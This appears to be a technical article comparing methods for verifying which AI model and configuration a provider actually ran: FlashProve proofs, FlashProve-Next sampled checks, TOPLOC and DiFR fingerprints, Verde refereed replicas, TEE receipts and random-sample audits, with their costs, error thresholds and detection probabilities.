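Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is faster partly because its work grows with the number of parameters each token uses, not with the size of the whole model. A batch still takes nearly four minutes, so an application that needs proof before it acts would have to wait.

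Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress". The team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and also wrote one of the two verifiers in Lean. That verifier agreed with the faster C++ one on every test proof. But Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The proving software isn't formally verified, and a bug in it could leak the weights, though it shouldn't make a false proof pass.

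The limit of 16 million requests probably also exists to protect the weights. Each proof opens part of the encoded data. With ordinary commitments of this type, an observer could eventually reconstruct the weights from these openings, as Song explains in *FlashProve-Next* (2026). *Sable* doesn't hide what it opens and would leak a closed model after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits open-weight models. At 50 requests a second, FlashProve would reach its 16-million-request limit in 3.7 days.

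### The cost beside a signature

Song puts FlashProve's proving time, counted per GPU, at 71–93 times an ordinary vLLM server's prefill time. Prefill is the single pass in which a model reads a whole text. The ratio would be lower for a typical chat answer, because generating tokens one by one takes more GPU time than reading them together.

A signature takes about half a millisecond on a CPU. Proving a 1,024-token request takes 9.2 seconds of GPU time even in a batch, about 18,000 times as long. A service handling 50 such requests a second would need around 460 H100s just for proofs. Ten million proofs would take up 188 TB, compared with less than 8 GB for ten million receipts.

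A receipt also needs confidential mode, so a fairer comparison includes it. Confidential mode reduces throughput by between 1% and almost 40%, which is still far less overhead than a proof adds.

### Why FlashProve-Next leaves the integer model behind

FlashProve proves an integer version of the model, while production servers use floating-point arithmetic. The two can choose different tokens in long answers, or when two candidates are almost tied. When they do, an honest provider can't prove the answer it sent. Song, an independent researcher, adds that these failures leak information, because whether a proof exists depends on the model's hidden intermediate values.

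FlashProve-Next checks the floating-point computation that the server actually ran. The engine runs unmodified while small hooks record the values that pass between operations. Later, the provider commits to this record, and a hash selects random blocks of the computation. The proof recomputes each selected block from its recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output lies within the rounding error allowed for that operation. Each check starts from recorded values, so rounding errors don't build up from block to block.

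The commitment also covers the number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. Song lists a changed system prompt and a lower reasoning effort among the substitutions this blocks directly. Zhang and colleagues suspected a cut in reasoning effort in the shadow-API audit.

The guarantee has a threshold. Let σ be the share of the computation, weighted by cost, that is outside tolerance. If a proof checks k random blocks, the chance that they all miss the bad part is at most (1 − σ)^k. A dishonest provider can redo the commitment in secret until the hash selects harmless blocks, so Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and requires the total chance of success to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰:

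2⁶⁴ × (1 − σ)^k ≤ 2⁻⁴⁰.

At a threshold of σ = 0.5, the number of samples k must be at least 104. Song uses 105 for each of three groups, 315 in total. The groups cover processing the input, the computation behind the generated tokens, and choosing those tokens. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raises the total to 2,073 samples, and a proof then takes about 6.6 times as much work.

At the default setting, the guarantee therefore doesn't rule out a provider that skips just under half of the computation or replaces just under half of the tokens. Song accepts this because the usual ways of saving money, such as routing a request to a smaller model, affect nearly all of the computation. Version 1 also excludes sampling settings chosen by the user, so applications that set their own temperature can't use it. In long prompts, a provider can skip parts of the attention calculation that barely affect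 the result. Song measured potential compute savings of 34–55% at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens when the proof checks only the attention outputs.

The measured results come from much smaller models than Maverick. Proving a response from Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds on an RTX 6000D GPU. That test used 153 samples and a weaker error bound of 2⁻²⁰, in a mode where the random seed comes from outside. The one-time setup proof for the same model took about an hour on a consumer GPU. Song also reports a proof for Qwen3-30B-A3B that took 1.49 seconds to make and 23 milliseconds to check. That proof revealed the pieces of the weights that it checked, so these times are weak evidence of how long a proof for a closed model would take.

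These figures don't yet show that FlashProve-Next needs less compute than FlashProve, which takes about a minute to prove a single 1,024-token request to a model with 27 times as many active parameters. The tests used different GPUs, so the comparison is rough. Song also has not yet proved that the faster prover used for the 450-second result keeps the weights secret.

In calibration tests on five models, none of 1.85 million matrix-multiplication blocks from honest runs fell outside Song's tolerance. Song's target is fewer than one failed proof per million honest responses. The tests are too small to confirm that target by themselves, because even if each proof checked only 153 blocks, the results would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about one in 4,000. The target also depends on the mathematical limits on rounding error and on whether the GPU code stays within them.

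### Recomputing the answer

Re-execution needs no elaborate proof. A checker runs the same model on the same prompt and compares the results.

*TOPLOC* (2025) describes a way to check which model produced an answer, using fingerprints of the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes for each token. The provider saves a compact encoding of some activations while generating the answer. The checker then runs the prompt and answer through its own copy of the model and compares the activations. This is much faster than the original inference because the checker already has the whole answer and can process its tokens together. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 KB for 1,024 tokens.

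*DiFR* (2025) offers two methods. With Token-DiFR, the checker reruns the model with the provider's random seed and compares the chosen tokens. The provider doesn't have to change its engine or send anything extra with the answer, but it must be able to reveal the seed. Activation-DiFR compares activations instead and doesn't need matching seeds.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts a technique called refereed delegation. The client gives the same job to several providers, and if their results differ, a referee decides who is right. In such schemes, the referee usually finds the first step at which the providers disagree and recomputes only that step. With a million steps, a binary search finds it in about 20 rounds.

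All these methods require someone besides the provider to hold the weights, because a checker can't work out from a hash or commitment what the model would have produced. In TOPLOC and DiFR, the checker holds the weights. In Verde, every replica does, and Song notes that at least one replica has to be honest. The checker or replica also needs the exact prompt the model received, including any hidden system prompt. Customers of a closed model have neither the weights nor the hidden prompt.

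### How rounding sets the error rate

The rounding differences between machines, described earlier, arise because the order of additions affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

A checker therefore has to decide how much difference to tolerate. A strict limit rejects honest answers, and a loose one lets small changes through. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of tokens differ between two honest machines, and that a changed configuration raises this to 1.5%. The number of tokens needed to tell them apart is approximately

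n = z² [√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ = 0.01 and p₁ = 0.015. For a 1% chance of error in each direction, z is 2.33 and n is about 10,600. If honest machines always agreed, a single mismatch would reveal a change, and one that affected 0.5% of tokens would almost certainly show up within 920. Arun and colleagues' RepOps library removes the noise by fixing the order of operations on all hardware, so that honest replicas match bit for bit.

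The clearest published results concern changes of model and precision:

| Method | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | Model, prompt or precision | Detected every time, with no false positives |
| Token-DiFR | Wrong configuration | Reliable detection with 5,000–10,000 tokens |
| Activation-DiFR | Minor quantization error | Detection from as little as one token |
| FlashProve-Next | Quantizing every matrix multiplication | 68.1% of the computation outside tolerance, or 100% when errors also count against later blocks that depend on them |

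Access to the weights makes a large difference. Cai and colleagues' text classifiers did no better than guessing at recognising 8-bit models from the answers alone. But Token-DiFR gives one result for a whole batch, which contains about 20 to 40 answers if they average 256 tokens, and doesn't show which ones were wrong.

### What this means for adapters

Song's list of seven kinds of cheating does not include a swapped adapter, and *TOPLOC* reports detecting changes only to the model, prompt and precision. The chance of detecting a wrong adapter therefore has to be inferred.

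A full proof like FlashProve's should be the most exact. The provider could merge each adapter into the base weights and commit to the result, and an answer from any other combination would almost always fail verification. At 39 minutes per commitment, committing to 100 merged versions of a model of Maverick's size would take 65 hours. A system that committed to the base and adapters separately would avoid most of this work, but its proofs would also have to cover the step that adds the adapter.

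The other methods can detect a wrong adapter only if it changes the model's values by more than rounding does. Storing a number in bf16, a common 16-bit format, can change it by up to about 0.4%. An adapter with a smaller effect on each layer might go undetected, though it might also barely change the answer. Token-DiFR is a poor fit for a server that picks an adapter per request, because one wrong 256-token answer makes up only 3–5% of a batch. Activation-DiFR is more promising because it can examine each answer separately.

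The threshold also matters for FlashProve-Next, whose default guarantee is set at 50% of the computation. Suppose a wrong adapter affects only 10%. The chance that 105 samples all miss it is 0.9¹⁰⁵, or about 0.0016%, so an accidental swap would almost certainly be detected. But a dishonest provider could keep generating new commitments until the samples missed the adapter, which would take about 64,000 attempts on average.

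### Comparison with receipts

| | Receipts from a TEE | Zero-knowledge proofs | Fingerprints and reruns | Refereed replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user trusts | Chip makers and measured code | Cryptography and the verifier's code | The checker | At least one honest replica, and the referee |
| Closed weights | Supported | Supported | Only if the vendor gives the checker a copy | Only if the vendor gives every replica a copy |
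| Adapters | Exact digest, if the code reports correctly | Exact for a full proof; uncertain for a sampled one | Depends on the adapter's effect compared with rounding | Exact with reproducible arithmetic |
| Who can read the prompt | Nobody outside the TEE, if clients encrypt to it | The provider and anyone who checks the proof | The provider and the checker | Every replica |
| Cost | Under 1 ms to sign, plus confidential mode | 71–93 times prefill time for FlashProve | Less than one extra run per checked answer | At least two full runs |
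| Readiness in December 2026 | Commercial services, with gaps in what they sign | Open-source prototypes | Research methods, best suited to open models | Research implementation |

Song objects that a signed receipt comes from the company that may be cheating. This is a fair criticism of an ordinary signature, but a receipt key bound to measured code limits what the operator can sign. Song also points out that a protocol built for particular confidential GPUs doesn't extend to other accelerators, such as Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, and this objection is harder to answer.

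Proofs don't hide the prompt from the provider, which has to process it to answer. A hospital that wants to keep patients' questions from the provider would still need a TEE or something like it.

### Checking a random sample

A service can sign a receipt for every response and have a checker test a random sample by proof or re-execution. The receipt lists the base weights, adapter and settings to use. If the result doesn't match, the receipt was false or the server made an error, even though the signature is valid.

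The client should choose which requests to check only after it has their answers and receipts. If the provider knew the selection in advance, it could run the claimed model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest. The provider also has to keep whatever data the check needs, such as the seed or recorded activations. If it doesn't supply that data, the client should count the check as failed. Otherwise, the provider could blame an outage whenever a check would expose a substitution.

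Suppose the provider substitutes another model in a share f of responses, the client checks a share q at random, and each check detects a substitution with probability d. Over N responses, the chance of catching at least one substitution is

P = 1 − (1 − qfd)^N.

With q = 1% and a perfect check (d = 1), this gives:

| Responses substituted | After 1,000 responses | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
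| 25% | 92% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

In Wu and colleagues' simulation, a gateway substituted a quarter of its responses, and an audit of the answers alone flagged it only 4% of the time. Sampling does much better, but it is slow to detect rare substitution. If 1% of responses are checked, a 95% chance of catching a gateway that substitutes 1% of them takes about 30,000 responses. A service that handles 50 requests a second reaches that number in ten minutes, while a hospital that asks 1,000 questions a day needs a month. Any particular answer still has a 99% chance of going unchecked, so for most answers the receipt remains the only evidence.

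Rerunning 1% of responses adds less than 1% to the computation, but proving 1% of them with FlashProve adds 70–90% of the prefill time of all the responses. Proving only 0.1% reduces that to 7–9%, but catching the same rate of substitution then takes ten times as many responses.

If a check wrongly rejects 1% of honest answers, checking 1% of 100,000 responses produces about ten false alarms. The checker should repeat a failed check on another machine before accusing anyone, and keep the original receipt and fingerprint as evidence.

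A service that combines receipts with proofs also has to link their identifiers for the model. The receipt contains a SHA-256 digest of the manifest, while FlashProve's commitment is computed from an encoded copy of the weights. Code inside a TEE could read the weights once, compute both values and sign the pair, much as Schnabl and colleagues' design does for original and quantized weights. This works only if both values correspond to the same weights. The Maverick test used a 4-bit copy, so a service running a 16-bit model would have to sign the link between the two copies, and the proof would show what the 4-bit copy produces.

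For closed models, the vendor could put the re-execution program and a second copy of the weights inside another TEE, which would keep both the weights and the prompts private. The check would then depend on hardware again, but if the second TEE used a different make of processor, an attacker would have to break both to hide a substitution.
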